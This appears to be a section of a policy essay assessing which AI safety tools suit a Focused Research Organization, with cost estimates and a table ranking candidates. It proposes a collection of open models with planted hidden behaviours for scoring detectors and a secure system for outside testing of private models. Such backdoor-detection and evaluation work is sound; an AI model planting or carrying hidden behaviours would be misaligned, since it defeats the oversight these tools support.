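Cheaper engineering does not necessarily strengthen the case for an FRO. Suppose half of the $30 million pays for writing software, and agents cut that half by three quarters. The total cost falls to $18.75 million. But rivals can use the same agents, so somebody else is more likely to build the tool. If the chance that nobody else would build it drops from a half to a quarter, the number of uses needed to break even rises from 6,000 to 7,500.

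Agents could also increase the number of uses, because they can run experiments day and night. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research, and plans to spend heavily on the computing this requires. A shared tool that thousands of agents used every day would quickly pass 6,000 uses. But each use would probably save much less than $20,000, since the agent's time costs little too.

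The quality of the code may not remain a problem for long. The software company Cognition released FrontierCode, which tests whether an AI model's changes are good enough to add to a software project. Its tasks come from open-source programmers and the projects they maintain, and it judges the changes using ordinary software tests and review by language models. In June 2026, Clark reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks, then added that a newer Claude model had reached about 30%. Agents will probably do much of the routine upkeep within a few years, but somebody will still have to decide which old features to keep, answer for mistakes and make sure an update doesn't change everyone's results without anyone noticing.

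Agents help less with the other shortages. They cannot give an outside team permission to use a company's weights. They can produce thousands of test models, but an independent person has to confirm that each contains the intended flaw and keep the answers from the companies whose detectors will be tested. They also cannot make a busy safety team switch from its own tool to a shared one.

A sensible team would therefore be smaller than a standard FRO and spend a larger share of its budget on computing. Eight people at $300,000 a year each would cost $7.2 million over three years, and $2 million a year for computing would bring the total to $13.2 million. That is well under the usual minimum for an FRO and not far above the grants that Atlas Computing wants for its founders. An existing nonprofit could host a team of this size, so the founders would need a good reason, such as neutrality,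 to set up a new organization.

### Sorting the candidates

| Candidate | Fit | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Test models with planted behaviours, and software for making new ones | Good | The goal is clear, open models are enough to start, and researchers with rival methods can all use them |
| A secure system for running outside tests on private models | Good, if a company commits to using it | Evaluators need it and it could outlast many models, but it is useless without companies' cooperation |
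| Tools for checking software specifications | Good | They do not depend on any particular AI model, and Lean is an encouraging precedent, though competitors are appearing |
| Shared software for recording and changing a model's internal activity | Doubtful | It could last for years, but agents make it cheap to build and several groups already publish their own code |
| A fully open model with complete training records | Doubtful | It allows research that weights alone do not, but Ai2 already supplies one and each new generation costs more money |
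| An atlas or set of autoencoders for one model | Poor | It will probably be out of date within about two years |
| A monitor for one company's newest model | Poor | The work needs private data, and the company has the strongest reason to do it |
| A complete explanation of an advanced model, or a proof that it is aligned | Poor | Nobody agrees on what would count as finished, and several approaches may have to run in parallel, as at Resolution |

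The procedure for making the test models would be the lasting product. The team could take 50 open models and plant a hidden behaviour in half of them. It would publish some of the 50 with the answers so that researchers could practise, and use the others to score new detectors. When a new generation of models arrived, the team would repeat the process. It should also add real cases as companies disclose them, so that not all the flaws are planted. At the end of the term, a government institute could take over the collection, since it would be small and the institute would need independent tests anyway.

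The secure testing system is a riskier project with a larger possible benefit. Open Philanthropy warned that rising security requirements would make outside scrutiny harder, and called for better technical infrastructure and rules for access. The system would let an evaluator send an approved test to a company's computers and get back the results, and proof of which model produced them, without holding the weights. An FRO could build a prototype on open models, but would need a company's permission to run it on private ones. Donors could pay for the prototype first and release the rest of the money only after at least one leading AI company had run it on an unreleased model and let the evaluator publish the result.
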